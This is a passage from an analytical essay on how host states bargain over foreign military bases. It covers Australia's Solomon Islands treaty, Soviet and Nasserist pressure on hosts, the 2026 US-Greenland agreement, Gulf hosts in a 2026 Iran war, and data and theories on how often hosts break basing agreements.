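China's money therefore explains the 2019 switch better than it explains the 2022 pact. Australia was the larger donor, so it should have won in 2022 if spending alone decided such matters.

The same test applies to the Australian treaty. Wale had criticised the ties with Beijing long before Australia offered him anything. In July 2026 he also protested about a Chinese missile test and told China to "be our friend, but don't threaten us", according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* transcript from Honiara. He probably preferred Australia without being paid to, and Australian money helped him act on that preference, above all by funding free education, his party's main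 campaign promise.

The constituency proposal is harder to defend. It became public in the week Wale was fighting a planned no-confidence motion, which his opponents later withdrew. Five years earlier, he had accused Sogavare of surviving such a vote with foreign money. His opponents could now make much the same charge against him. The Lowy Institute's commentary on the offer warned that it would bring Australian aid close to the centre of a political system known for patronage.

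### Loyalty or a reason to court rivals

A denial payment is worth making if it is smaller than the expected cost it avoids. Suppose a Chinese base in Solomon Islands would cost Australia a hypothetical US$500 million a year in extra defence spending. Paying US$49 million a year then makes sense if it cuts the chance of a base by at least about ten percentage points. Australia cannot observe the chance of a base with or without the treaty, so it could pay for decades to prevent a base that China never intended to build.

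How much a host can charge depends on whether the payer believes the rival might get in. Wale told reporters at the signing that his country had been "a source of uncertainty and doubt" and that "those days are done". If Australia fully believes him, Solomon Islands will have less bargaining power when the ten years are up. A host that wants the payments to continue therefore has reason to preserve some doubt, for example by renewing contacts with China shortly before each negotiation.

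Events since 2022 partly support the view that hosts learn from denial payments to court rivals. Other Pacific governments could see Australia's offers to Solomon Islands grow from tens of millions of dollars to hundreds of millions after Solomon Islands made its pact with China. Vanuatu was reportedly discussing a separate agreement with China while it negotiated with Australia. But the other Pacific countries also had their own reasons for wanting an agreement, such as climate migration in Tuvalu or banking in Nauru. Australia may also have approached some of them first, in which case they did not need to court a rival.

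Higher payments also did not reliably produce loyalty. Sogavare accepted Australian troops and budget support but signed a pact with China. Manele accepted the police package and kept the pact. The large change came when Wale, who already distrusted the pact, became prime minister. This suggests that Australia has secured Wale's cooperation, but that Solomon Islands' cooperation may last only as long as his majority.

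The form of the payment could change that. According to the Lowy Institute's commentary on the treaty, many families rely on their member of parliament for help with school fees. Free education would let them vote without worrying about losing this help. Money for constituencies would instead strengthen the members who hand it out. Work and visas in Australia also reach households directly. A later government that broke with Australia would then have to explain to voters why these benefits had stopped.

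This depends on whether the benefits arrive. PINA's *Dr Aqorau challenges Australia* (2026) reported that, two days after the signing, the Solomon Islands scholar Transform Aqorau challenged Australia to make the treaty deliver tangible benefits. The next general election is due in 2028, by which time the education policy will have had little more than a year of treaty funding.

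## Threats, economic pressure and force against hosts

Australia is paying Solomon Islands to keep Chinese forces out. A government can also oppose another power's base by threatening the host, and a tenant can threaten a host that wants it to leave or won't give it enough. Threats often cost less than payments, but hosts have given in to some and ignored others.

### Four ways to attack a tenant's access

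Pettyjohn and Kavanagh identify four strategies that a third power can use against a tenant: bullying, bribing, delegitimising and inciting.

Bullying means threatening the host with military or economic punishment for giving the tenant access. In October 1952 the Soviet Union told Denmark that it considered foreign bases there a threat to Soviet safety, and that the Danish government would be responsible for the consequences. Denmark then refused to let the United States set up air bases. Its parliament did not approve a bill allowing American bases on Danish soil until 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump signs US-Denmark-Greenland agreement to bolster Arctic security after prolonged tensions* (2026).

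A threat can also restrict what a tenant does at an existing base. After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, it threatened to strike any base used for such flights. Japan hosted some of the planes, and public support there for American bases had fallen to 8 percent by 1958. In July 1960 Japan asked the United States to remove the U-2s, and the United States did so but kept its bases there.

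A bribe to close a base is the denial payment described in earlier cases, such as Russia's offer to Bakiyev. In the rent formula, a believable threat works much like a bribe. If a rival can cost the host $50 million a year for as long as the base stays open, the host's floor, the lowest rent it will accept, rises by that amount, just as it would if the rival offered the same sum to close the base. A rival that offers a bribe has to pay if the host agrees. A rival that makes a threat loses little if the host gives in, but if the host refuses, it must either carry out the threat or lose credibility.

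Delegitimising means using propaganda to make a foreign base, or the whole practice of basing troops abroad, seem unacceptable. In 1953 the Soviet delegation asked the UN General Assembly to call for the "liquidation" of all military bases on foreign territory. This takes little more than airtime and diplomacy, but the results are hard to measure. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh show that American officials thought Soviet propaganda harmed their access, but they can't show how much access was lost because of it.

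Inciting means stirring up opposition inside the host country. A rival can give money or training to groups that oppose the base, but more often it publicises soldiers' crimes and exaggerates the size of protests. During base talks between the United States and Spain in 1978, left-wing Spanish magazines cited forged documents to claim that Washington had a policy of manipulating host governments and terrorist groups. American officials suspected a Soviet campaign to wreck the talks. Inciting is cheap and easy to deny, though a rival that is caught may discredit the opponents it meant to help. Inciting overlaps heavily with delegitimising, since both rely mostly on propaganda.

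Rivals combine threats, propaganda and money because each makes up for a weakness in another. A government that closes a base under threat looks weak, but propaganda against the base gives it a more respectable reason, and money replaces the lost rent. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union attacked the Shah of Iran in its broadcasts, then indicated that it would stop the attacks and provide economic aid if he broke with the United States, but he refused to do so.

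During the Vietnam War, China warned that it might retaliate against Japan if American forces bombed Chinese territory. Japan's peace movement cited the warning as evidence that the bases could draw the country into the war, so the threat also helped stir up domestic opposition. Nearly 18 million Japanese people protested against the war between 1965 and 1970, though many would surely have done so without the warning.

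### Nasser's campaign against Wheelus

Wheelus was an American air base near Tripoli, Libya. The country became independent under King Idris in December 1951. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Years of Wheelus* reports that Libyans had suffered under Italian colonial rule and more or less transferred their resentment to the Americans and British, who stayed after the Second World War. Gamal Abdel Nasser, the president of neighbouring Egypt, was the leading advocate of Arab nationalism, the view that Arab states should unite and free themselves from foreign influence. His government used Cairo Radio to attack Arab rulers who hosted Western forces.

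Saudi Arabia was an earlier target. King Saud announced that the United States would have to leave its air base at Dhahran when the agreement expired in April 1962. Time reported that he gave no reasons, but Pettyjohn and Kavanagh conclude that the Saudi government feared Arab nationalist attacks would endanger the monarchy if the Americans stayed.

In a speech on 22 February 1964, Nasser turned to Libya and said that no country could claim to be independent while it hosted foreign bases. He also warned that the bases could be used to help Israel against Arabs, and falsely claimed that this had happened during the 1956 Suez war. Within days Idris announced that Libya would not renew the American agreement when it expired in 1970.

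Washington took Nasser's part in this seriously enough that in March the State Department instructed its ambassador in Cairo to discuss Wheelus with him, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*. The ambassador first asked for guidance on how important the base was.

The talks with Libya soon stalled. Parliament had committed the government to ending the foreign bases completely, and Africa Confidential reported that American negotiators were surprised to hear nearly the same demands in private as in public. The Libyans insisted that discussions start from abrogation, meaning an end to the agreement before its term. In May the U.S. State Department instructed the embassy to tell Idris that such matters "require time" (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy Office in Baida*).

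The delay was deliberate. In a White House memo from that summer, published by the U.S. State Department, an official referred to "our effort to stall for time". The official thought it better to bargain for what Washington could get than "to be thrown out standing on our treaty right to stay till 1971". American officials tried to hint that the United States would leave earlier, but the Air Force would not let them say so.

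Nasser kept up the pressure during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967 by claiming that American jets from Libya were secretly helping Israel. Riots broke out in Tripoli, and the United States evacuated American civilians. Libya then wanted a commitment to close Wheelus in any similar emergency. After five hours of negotiation, the two governments agreed only to consult about it, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Idris told the American ambassador that even this worried him, and asked whether Washington had agreed freely or under Libyan pressure. He seems to have been less eager to close the base than his government.

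Muammar Qaddafi overthrew Idris in September 1969. The handover of Wheelus Air Force Base took nine months, although Pettyjohn and Kavanagh write that he expelled the Americans immediately. The last 48 air force personnel left for Germany on 11 June 1970, according to the U.S. State Department's *Wheelus Air Force Base Closure*, and the permanent buildings passed to Libya under the agreement.

The United States therefore left only about six months before its rights ran out. Nasser's campaign helped obtain the promise not to renew, but neither the riots nor the coup shortened the American stay by much. Oil may also have contributed to the promise, since Libya had begun exporting it in 1961 and needed the rent less each year. A fixed term gave Idris a way to satisfy his critics without forcing the Americans out, and gave Washington more than six years to find alternatives.

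### When the tenant refuses to leave or wants more

A tenant can keep a base against the host's will if its treaty has no end date, it can supply the base itself, and the host is too weak to expel it. The United States has all three advantages at Guantanamo Bay. It leased the site from Cuba in 1903, and under a 1934 treaty the lease lasts until both governments agree to change it or the United States abandons the base.

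Cuba's government has opposed the US lease at Guantánamo Bay since soon after the 1959 revolution and refuses to cash the annual rent cheques of about $4,000. In 1964 it cut off the base's water supply, so the United States built a desalination plant. The lease has no end date, so Cuba cannot refuse to renew it, and Cuba no longer provides any service to the base that it could withhold. Attacking the base would mean war with a far stronger state.

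President Donald Trump demanded ownership of Greenland, although the United States already had wide access to it under a 1951 defence agreement, amended in 2004. Greenland is a self-governing territory of Denmark with about 57,000 people. The United States had 17 military installations and more than 10,000 personnel there during the Cold War, but by 2026 it had only Pituffik Space Base, with 150 to 200 troops. Trump said that "one way or the other, we're going to have Greenland", and refused to rule out taking it by force.

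This changed what Denmark and Greenland risked by refusing. A host that believes the tenant might seize its territory compares the tenant's offer with losing that territory rather than with having no base, so many terms it would otherwise reject seem acceptable.

But the threats also had drawbacks for Washington. Denmark sent more troops to Greenland, where its European partners held exercises, and raised its Arctic defence spending. Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen warned that an American takeover would end NATO. In January 2026 Trump said he would not use force and dropped a threat of higher tariffs on European goods, after meeting NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, at Davos. The German Marshall Fund's *Sovereignty Not for Sale* found it unclear at the time what the United States had gained. Greenland's prime minister, Jens-Frederik Nielsen, told reporters that he had not taken part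 in the talks and did not know what was in the agreement, according to Dawn's *Greenland PM says does not know what is in agreement*.

Months of negotiation followed. The old agreement required the United States to "consult with and inform" Denmark and Greenland before making significant changes. ThePrint's *US seeks carte blanche for unbridled military presence in Greenland* (2026) reported that in February American negotiators wanted to remove every limit on the US military presence in Greenland. Denmark and Greenland had other support by then, and on 7 September they signed the *Joint Declaration by the European Union* (Council of the European Union, 2026) on relations between the EU and Greenland.

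The three governments signed their own agreement in New York on 22 September. The text, published by the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lets the United States expand Pituffik and open defence areas at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig, on terms the parties still have to agree. It also says the United States "may establish additional defense areas". The parties must agree on the details of each additional area, and if they have not agreed within 90 days, the matter goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers. The clause provides no further step if the ministers disagree. The United States could argue that it has a right to the new area and only the details remain to be settled, while Denmark could argue that no area can open until everyone agrees.

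The United States also gained some influence over who else may operate in Greenland. Percival (2026), in *Trump secures Greenland military deal*, reports that Washington gets a say over sensitive foreign investments, and that countries outside NATO need the consent of all three governments to set up military facilities. The Associated Press describes the second rule as an outright ban on installations by non-members. Under either version, China and Russia cannot set up military facilities there without Washington's agreement, much as Australia's treaties restrict them in the Pacific.

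In return, the agreement reaffirms Danish sovereignty and recognises the Greenlanders' right to self-determination. The United States must also award base contracts to Greenlandic firms as far as possible. But the agreement has no expiry date, can be changed only by mutual consent, and would bind an independent Greenland. A future government will therefore have no renewal talks in which to seek better terms.

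Greenland's 31-member parliament approved the agreement by 16 votes to none on 3 November, according to B.T.'s *Grønlands parlament stemmer ja til USA-aftale* (2026). Denmark's parliament approved it by 109 votes to none on 19 November. ABC News' *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US* (2026) reported that the agreement would enter into force once the United States had been formally notified in a diplomatic note.

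The United States has secured more bases in Greenland and a permanent agreement, but not ownership or unlimited access. It could probably have obtained some of this without threats, since the 1951 agreement already allowed a large presence. Barsoe and Jeppesen (2026), in *Greenland welcomes US military pact but trust still shaky*, found that many Greenlanders were relieved but still distrusted Washington. At the signing, Trump did not answer when reporters asked whether he had now ruled out acquiring the island.

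### The Gulf hosts in the 2026 war with Iran

The six Arab monarchies of the Gulf host American or other Western forces within range of Iran. In January 2026, as the United States prepared for a possible attack on Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates said publicly that they would not let anyone use their territory or airspace for it. Oman was mediating between Washington and Tehran.

None of this protected the six Gulf monarchies. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, Iran launched thousands of drones and missiles at all six, according to Ya Libnan's *Iran war transforms Arab Gulf region* (2026). The strikes hit American bases and civilian sites. A photograph in Middle East Monitor's *America's Gulf Bases Are Turning Allies into Targets* (2026) shows smoke from the fuel tanks at Kuwait's international airport after a drone attack on 1 April.

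Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Qatar's economy shrank by 7 percent in the first quarter, though the war began only a month before the quarter ended. The closure would have hurt the Gulf states even if they had no foreign bases, so hosting bases did not cause all of their losses.

Iran's attacks gave the hosts only a weak reason to expel American forces. A threat persuades a host to comply only if the host expects compliance to keep it safe, and Iran had also attacked hosts that refused to take part in the war. Iran may not have believed those refusals, since it could not easily check what American forces were doing at the bases. A host that closed its base would also lose some protection against Iran.

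Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf states might want to shut down US bases* (2026) argued in April that the bases had become a liability. In June, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on reaching a settlement. The memorandum did not address the Gulf states' main security concerns, which strengthened the argument.

The hosts have mostly responded by reducing their dependence on the United States. *The Iran War Is Pushing the Gulf Beyond Washington* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, describes them as diversifying their defences, trade routes and diplomatic partners. Hellyer (2026) wrote in *How the Iran War Forced the Gulf to Rethink Its Security* that they had little choice but to build a credible collective security system. In October, Salem (2026) still expected the United States to remain central, but on different terms, in *The US will remain central to Gulf and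 Arab security*.

The tenant itself may reduce its presence. *U.S. Bases in the Gulf Have Lost Their Sanctuary*, published by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, argues that the United States will have to decide how much infrastructure it can sustain there. In the rent formula, the war has raised the hosts' costs and lowered the bases' value to the tenant. But it has also made the hosts more afraid of Iran, which lowers their costs because they value protection more.

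### Iceland's threat to close Keflavik

A host can also use its base to make threats. Iceland, a NATO member with no army and about 220,000 people in the mid-1970s, hosted an American air base at Keflavik. Aircraft based there tracked Soviet submarines entering the Atlantic, and no other site covered those waters as effectively.

Iceland's economy depended mainly on fishing, and it wanted British trawlers out of its waters. It extended its fishing limit to 50 nautical miles in 1972 and to 200 in 1975. Britain sent warships to protect its trawlers, and the two sides' ships rammed each other repeatedly. Icelandic ministers warned that they might close the base at Keflavik or leave NATO if the alliance could not restrain Britain. In February 1976 Iceland broke off diplomatic relations with Britain, the first time one NATO member had done this to another.

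Britain settled that June, accepting the 200-mile limit in return for six months of fishing by an average of 24 trawlers a day. Iceland could not beat the British navy, but it could damage something Britain's strongest ally valued highly, which gave Washington a reason to press London to compromise.

The base was probably not the only reason Iceland won. Many governments were moving towards 200-mile fishing limits by then, and Britain was about to adopt one for its own waters as part of a European Community change that took effect in January 1977.

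Iceland's threat was believable partly because many Icelanders already wanted the Americans to leave. It could also worry Washington without Iceland having to close anything. But Iceland relied on NATO for its defence, so carrying out the threat would have hurt Iceland too, and if a government had repeated it in every dispute, nobody would have believed it for long.

### When threats work

Economic threats work best when the host depends on one supplier or market and cannot replace it. Arab states embargoed oil during the 1967 and 1973 wars with Israel. In 1967 the United States raised production to cover the shortage, and the Arab states lost revenue and customers. By 1973 Saudi Arabia had replaced the United States as the supplier of last resort. Arab producers cut output by 5 percent, promised further cuts each month, and offered friendly countries their normal supply. This time most European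 allies refused to let the United States use their air bases for an airlift to Israel.

The offer of normal supplies helped because it gave the Europeans a clear reward for refusing. Russia had a similar advantage over Kyrgyzstan because it was the country's main fuel supplier. Iran gave the Gulf states no such reward in 2026.

Iceland escaped this kind of pressure in the 1950s. After it extended its fishing limits in 1952, British trawler owners blocked its fish from British ports. The Soviet Union bought much of the fish instead, so Iceland kept its new limits. A host with a single large creditor is exposed to similar pressure unless another lender will refinance the debt.

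Military threats work best against a host without a protector it trusts. In August 1958, American and British aircraft were crossing Israel to support a British intervention in Jordan. The Soviet Union objected, and two days later Israel, which had no formal security guarantee, demanded that the flights stop. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, rebuked Israel for giving in and said the United States would defend it against a communist attack. Within two days, Israel let the flights resume for a limited time. In the early 1980s, NATO members also accepted new American missiles despite Soviet warnings that the host countries would become nuclear targets.

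Denmark in 1952 does not fit this pattern, because it already belonged to NATO when it gave in. Timing may explain its decision better, since Pettyjohn and Kavanagh suggest that intimidation is more likely to succeed while talks are still going on. A host that refuses a new base gives up only a possible benefit, whereas closing an existing one loses income and offends an ally. A separate RAND study advises American planners not to expect too much from peacetime policies, because the nature of the conflict and the host's broader alignment are likely to affect wartime access more.

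A protector can also threaten its host. In 1973 President Richard Nixon reportedly told Portugal that the United States would withdraw its security commitment unless Portugal let it use the air base at Lajes, in the Azores. Portugal was the only European ally to agree, though doing so exposed it to Arab retaliation.

In June 2025 New Zealand disclosed that it had suspended NZ$18.2 million in aid to the Cook Islands, a self-governing Pacific country of about 15,000 people who hold New Zealand citizenship. The two countries are supposed to consult on defence and security, but in February the Cook Islands' prime minister, Mark Brown, had signed a strategic partnership and other agreements with China without first showing New Zealand the texts. The agreements covered areas such as infrastructure and seabed minerals, and did not include a base. New Zealand said that Brown's government had to repair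 the relationship.

Brown resisted New Zealand's pressure over his agreement with China, but days before signing it he dropped a plan for a separate Cook Islands passport, saying New Zealand had threatened his people's citizenship. China could replace the suspended aid, but not Cook Islanders' right to live and work in New Zealand.

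## Domestic politics and how often hosts break agreements

A host can turn against a base because of domestic politics, even when no rival has made an offer or a threat. In May 1975 Cambodia's new Khmer Rouge government seized an American merchant ship, the *Mayaguez*. Thailand's prime minister, Kukrit Pramoj, forbade the United States to use its air bases in his country for a rescue. President Gerald Ford used them anyway, after Thai generals had quietly signalled their approval.

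Both governments still wanted a small American force to stay in Thailand. But Kukrit then called an election and, to win votes, demanded that American troops accept Thai jurisdiction or leave within four months. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh write that the talks reached an impasse and the last troops left in the summer of 1976.

### Why new democracies contest foreign bases

Thailand's election fits an argument that Alexander Cooley made in a 2005 article, *Base Politics*, and developed in a 2008 book of the same name. In the book, Cooley argues that a base's fate depends partly on how much the host's regime relies on the tenant, for instance for money, protection or international standing. It also depends on how credible the host's institutions are, meaning whether courts, parliaments and settled procedures make a government keep its predecessors' promises. Depending on the combination, a host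 accepts the base, is indifferent to it, turns it into a political issue or contests it. By this logic, a base is safest where the regime needs the tenant and is bound by its institutions, and most exposed where neither is true.

Cooley rates consolidated democracies, whose elections, courts and parties are well established, as the most reliable hosts, followed by dictatorships and then democratising states.

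Cooley and Hopkin, in *Party Politics and Base Politics*, trace the risk that new democracies will break basing agreements to their political parties. A new party has few loyal voters and little money, so its leaders take hard positions to keep their activists. A foreign base is an easy target because nationalism wins votes and a dictator often agreed to the base in secret. After several elections, the surviving parties compete for moderate voters and expect to govern. By then an elected parliament has usually approved the basing agreement, and breaking it would damage the country's credibility.

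Their evidence comes from Spain, which became a democracy after Francisco Franco died in 1975. In 1986 the Socialist government of Felipe González denounced the American bombing of Libya and refused to let the United States use Spanish bases for it. A 1988 accord cut American troops in Spain by about 40 percent. In 2004 another Socialist, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, won an election and within days ordered Spanish troops out of Iraq. But he let the United States keep using its bases at Morón and Rota to support the war. American officials in Spain had prepared for a request to stop and were surprised when none came.

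Party politics may not fully explain this change. The United States had left Torrejón, its most controversial Spanish base, in 1992, so Zapatero's voters had less to object to. Spain's refusal in 2026 to let American bombers fly from Morón against Iran also counts against the theory, because Spain had been a stable democracy for decades. The basing agreement survived, which suggests that stable institutions protect peacetime access better than contingency access.

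Public anger by itself has seldom closed a base. In September 1995 three American servicemen abducted and raped a 12-year-old girl on the Japanese island of Okinawa, and more than 85,000 people joined a protest there the next month. Aldrich (2009), in a review of *Base Politics*, notes that over 48,000 American personnel, dependants and civilians were still on the island more than a decade later. He adds that the American presence in Italy did not suffer after a Marine aircraft cut a ski-lift cable in 1998 and killed 20 people. But the Okinawa protests helped bring about a 1996 agreement between Japan and the United States to reduce the number of bases on the island.

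Yeo (2011) has another explanation for why large protests fail. He interviewed activists, politicians and officials in five host countries, including the Philippines and Ecuador, and found that a movement's chances depend on what the host's political elite believes about security. In Italy, for example, a demonstration of nearly 100,000 people did not stop the expansion of an American base at Vicenza. Japan and Italy are both consolidated democracies whose elites mostly favour the American alliance, so Yeo's explanation and Cooley's both fit them.

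### Whether dictators or new democracies are less reliable

Pettyjohn and Kavanagh accept much of Cooley's theory but rank dictatorships, rather than democratising states, as the least reliable hosts. A dictator can change course with little warning, and his agreements rarely outlast him because the next government wants to distance itself from him. Trouble in a democratising state usually passes sooner and may end with an agreement that an elected government has approved.

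Greece followed this course. Military rule ended in 1974 after seven years, and the American bases then dominated Greece's relations with Washington for nearly a decade. But in 1989 Constantine Mitsotakis campaigned on keeping the basing agreement and won easily. The United States later closed most of its Greek bases by choice, and the one that remained, at Souda Bay, has caused little controversy.

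The study classifies enough of the hosts that evicted American forces to allow a rough check on the two rankings.

| Type of host | Evictions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian | 7 | Ethiopia, Iran, Libya, Morocco, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Uzbekistan |
| Democratising | 4 | Ecuador, Kyrgyzstan, Philippines, Thailand |
| Consolidated democracy | 2 | France, Panama |

The count supports Pettyjohn and Kavanagh, but it doesn't adjust for how many hosts of each type there were or how long they hosted bases. If the United States had twice as many authoritarian hosts as democratising ones, seven evictions by authoritarian hosts and four by democratising ones would mean almost the same risk per host.

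The two rankings also differ partly over whom to blame when an agreement ends. Ferdinand Marcos, the Philippine dictator, extended the American bases' stay, and the elected Senate that came after him ended it. One could blame the new democracy, or the dictator for making an agreement that his successors would not accept. Cooley wrote in 2005 that nondemocratic regimes were "inherently unreliable hosts", so his disagreement with Pettyjohn and Kavanagh is narrower than the rankings suggest.

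### How often hosts have challenged American access

Pettyjohn and Kavanagh built their record of peacetime access from changes to basing agreements. They excluded protests and hostile speeches, which show that people opposed a base but not whether the opposition had any effect. They also excluded changes that the United States made entirely by choice.

They record three kinds of challenge: evictions, restrictions and higher prices. A restriction could be a duty to consult the host, a shorter lease, more host authority over the site or the troops, a ban on some kinds of force, or a cut in numbers.

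The record to 2014 contains 17 evictions, 38 price rises and 57 restrictions, or 112 challenges in total. These come from a little over 90 separate decisions, because 18 of the price rises came with narrower rights and are also counted as restrictions.

| Period | Challenges | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1954–1969 | 36 | 2.3 |
| 1970–1990 | 49 | 2.3 |
| 1991–2000 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 2002–2014 | 19 | 1.5 |

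Hosts challenged American access just as often per year between 1954 and 1969 as they did later in the Cold War. The annual rate nearly doubled after 2001, when the United States sought bases in new places for its war on terrorism. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh describe the later Cold War as the peak of these challenges, but that period was also the longest.

Transactional hosts that were not consolidated democracies made 34 of the 49 challenges between 1970 and 1990, and 12 of the 19 after 2001. These counts alone are not strong evidence against paying such hosts for access, because Pettyjohn and Kavanagh do not report what share of all hosts were of this kind. If the share was about 70 percent in the earlier period, these hosts would have made about 34 of the 49 challenges even if they were no more likely than other hosts to make one.

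The figures also don't show how often hosts broke their agreements, but it was less often than the 17 evictions suggest. The count includes hosts that let an agreement expire, as they had every right to do. Saudi Arabia did this in 1962, Ecuador in 2009 and Kyrgyzstan in 2014. Uzbekistan used a clause in its 2001 agreement that gave the United States 180 days to leave. The count also includes Saudi Arabia in 2003, although the study says elsewhere that the United States decided to leave because of growing limits on its access.

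### Requests for particular operations

Pettyjohn and Kavanagh's 90 percent approval rate for contingency access comes from 1,126 formal American requests. Hosts granted 1,014 of them in full, restricted 57 and refused 55.

That average covers very different operations. About three in ten of the approvals were for humanitarian aid and disaster relief, which hosts approved almost automatically. Hosts approved 77 percent of requests for major combat operations, but 55 percent (18 of 33) for limited punitive strikes. A limited strike leaves the target able to retaliate, and a nearby host is easier to reach than the United States. The overall approval rate fell below 75 percent in seven of the years studied, including 1973, when the United States was supplying Israel, 1986, when it bombed Libya, and 2003, when it invaded Iraq.

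Hosts with a lasting elite consensus in favour of the American presence approved 97 percent of requests, and transactional hosts approved 81 percent. Countries where the United States had no peacetime basing approved 91 percent. A tenant that pays for a base mainly to use it in a war may therefore be wasting its money. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the United States may ask a country without a base only when it has good reason to expect a yes.

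The figures leave out requests that Washington considered but never made. In 1964, American planners wanted to use Wheelus in Libya for a hostage rescue in Congo, but the State Department stopped the Air Force from asking, mainly because it feared for the base talks with Libya. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh found such restraint relatively infrequent, though it is hard to count. They also suspect that records mention overflight mostly when a host objected, so the figures may overstate how often hosts object. Leaving overflight out did not significantly change their results.

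Pettyjohn and Kavanagh classified the regimes of current hosts using ratings from Freedom House, an organisation that grades political freedom. Their findings on regime type are therefore better supported than their findings on transactional hosts, for which they judged each host's motive themselves.

These figures cover only the United States, which was the strongest military power throughout the period. A weaker tenant may do worse. France, for example, had to withdraw its troops from Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger in 2022 and 2023, after coups in all three. The data also end in 2014, before most of the current rivalry between the United States and China over access.

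### Two legislatures that turned down money

Under Turkey's 1982 constitution, only parliament can approve the stationing of foreign troops. In early 2003 the United States wanted to invade northern Iraq from Turkey and offered it $6 billion. Of that, $4 billion was economic aid that Turkey could use to secure $24 billion in loan guarantees. The United States also offered an immediate bridge loan of $8.5 billion. Washington was so confident that, as Yeo notes, the Pentagon ordered troops in Germany to deploy to Turkey before it had permission.

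On 1 March parliament voted 264 to 250 in favour of the motion, but 19 members abstained, which left it just short of the majority it needed. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the leader of the governing party, had supported the motion. Cooley blames the defeat on the party's inexperience in managing its new majority and its bad relations with the army, which reportedly wanted to see the party embarrassed. In Putnam's terms this was an involuntary defection, because the leadership wanted the deal but could not deliver it.

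More money might have won over the few more members needed. But a tenant can rarely tell in advance which votes it will lack, and a larger offer can make the government look as if it is selling the country's consent. Turkish members also had to consider the large street protests and the risk of a war next door.

The Philippines' 1987 constitution bars foreign bases without the Senate's approval and provides for a referendum. On 16 September 1991 the Senate voted 12 to 11 against a treaty that would have kept the American navy at Subic Bay for another ten years. Approval needed a two-thirds majority.

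The Philippine case is weaker evidence that money fails to secure bases, because the US offer had fallen. The new treaty promised $203 million a year, compared with $481 million a year in cash and direct aid under the 1988 deal. It left out Clark air base because the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in June had buried the base in ash. Some senators might have accepted a higher offer, but others opposed foreign bases regardless of payment.

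Brown and Dulay (2020), in *Barracks and barricades*, explain the Philippine decisions by the government's risk of being overthrown. A government that fears for its survival values the tenant's money and protection, so it keeps the base. When the risk is low, it worries more about looking subservient to a foreign power and reduces the tenant's access. They drew on the historical record and access to some of the people who made the decisions.

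Corazon Aquino, who replaced Marcos in 1986, had opposed the bases but kept them while a communist insurgency was strong. By 1991 the insurgency had weakened and the Cold War was ending. Aquino still had reason to want American support because soldiers had tried several times to overthrow her, and her government pushed to keep the bases. The Senate, whose members were in much less danger, ended them.

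Unlike Cooley's theory, this one explains why the Philippines kept the bases at first and ended them five years later. The country was a new democracy from 1986 onwards, so its political system alone can't explain the change. But Brown and Dulay test their theory on only one country, and the end of the Cold War reduced the need for the bases at about the same time as the insurgency declined.

### Niger in 2024 and Ecuador in 2025

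Soldiers overthrew Niger's elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, in July 2023. The United States had about 1,000 troops in the country and had spent more than $100 million on a drone base at Agadez. It suspended much of its aid after the coup. In March 2024 the military government cancelled the agreement covering the troops, and the Americans completed their withdrawal that September.

Cooley's theory fits this case well. The new rulers did not owe their power to the agreement, which an earlier government had made, and no parliament or court could hold them to it. They also depended less on the United States, because it had already cut their aid and Russia was willing to send military trainers. The expensive base at Agadez gave the United States a strong reason to stay, but the rulers wanted it to leave more than they wanted a higher rent.

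Ecuador shows how a decision against bases can outlast the government that made it. From 1999 the United States flew anti-drug missions from an air base at Manta under a ten-year agreement. President Rafael Correa refused to renew it, and the Americans left in 2009. By then, voters had approved a new constitution that banned foreign bases.

President Daniel Noboa wanted foreign help against violent drug gangs and asked voters to lift Ecuador's ban on foreign military bases. In a referendum on 16 November 2025, about 60 percent voted to keep it. Noboa's request fits Brown and Dulay's theory, since his government faced a serious internal threat. The result fits only if voters were less worried about the gangs than he was, or doubted that a foreign base would help. Either way, the United States could not get a base just by paying Noboa, and a rival wouldn't have had to pay him to keep the Americans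 out.

### Paying a ruler and paying a state

A tenant usually negotiates with whoever is in power, and its payments often strengthen that person more than the country. Cooley gives Uzbekistan as an example. In 2002 the United States paid $15 million to use the Karshi-Khanabad air base. It also gave the Uzbek army equipment worth $120 million and the security services $82 million. In July 2004 the State Department cancelled $18 million in aid over human rights abuses, but a month later the Defense Department awarded Uzbekistan $21 million in weapons and military assistance.

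These payments helped President Islam Karimov keep control, but they did not stop him from evicting the Americans in 2005.

Even a loyal ruler can guarantee access only while he is in power. Suppose he has a 10 percent chance of losing office each year and any successor would close the base. A ten-year agreement then has about a one-in-three chance of lasting its full term. A tenant that builds a runway expecting to use it for 20 years has about a one-in-eight chance of keeping it that long.

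Whether a successor government closes the base depends partly on how the tenant paid. If the money went to the old ruler's family, the new government loses little by ending the deal and can gain support by denouncing it. In Spain, politicians who came after Franco accused the United States of tacitly condoning his repression. Under a 1953 agreement, the United States had given his government $226 million in military and economic aid.

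If the money from a base goes into the public budget or supports many jobs, a new government that closes the base has to replace it. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh observe that candidates who campaign against bases often soften their position after they win, because they don't want to give up the income or the protection. In Kyrgyzstan, for example, the Manas base outlasted Presidents Akayev and Bakiyev and closed only when its lease ran out.

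Paying the state is harder to arrange. It usually costs more, because the payment has to compensate the public for harm as well as satisfy the ruler. It can also require a vote in parliament, which gives opponents a chance to block the deal. The American offer to Turkey was mostly money for the state, and parliament still refused it. The advantage is that a later government that dislikes the agreement has to decide whether it can manage without the income.

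## Treaty terms meant to hold a host to its word

A tenant that pays the state rather than its ruler still depends on later governments to honour what an earlier one signed. It can try to protect itself with a tighter agreement, but no agreement can cover everything that might happen over several decades. *Contracting States* (2009), by Alexander Cooley and Hendrik Spruyt, applies an economic theory of such incomplete contracts to deals in which states share or transfer sovereign rights.

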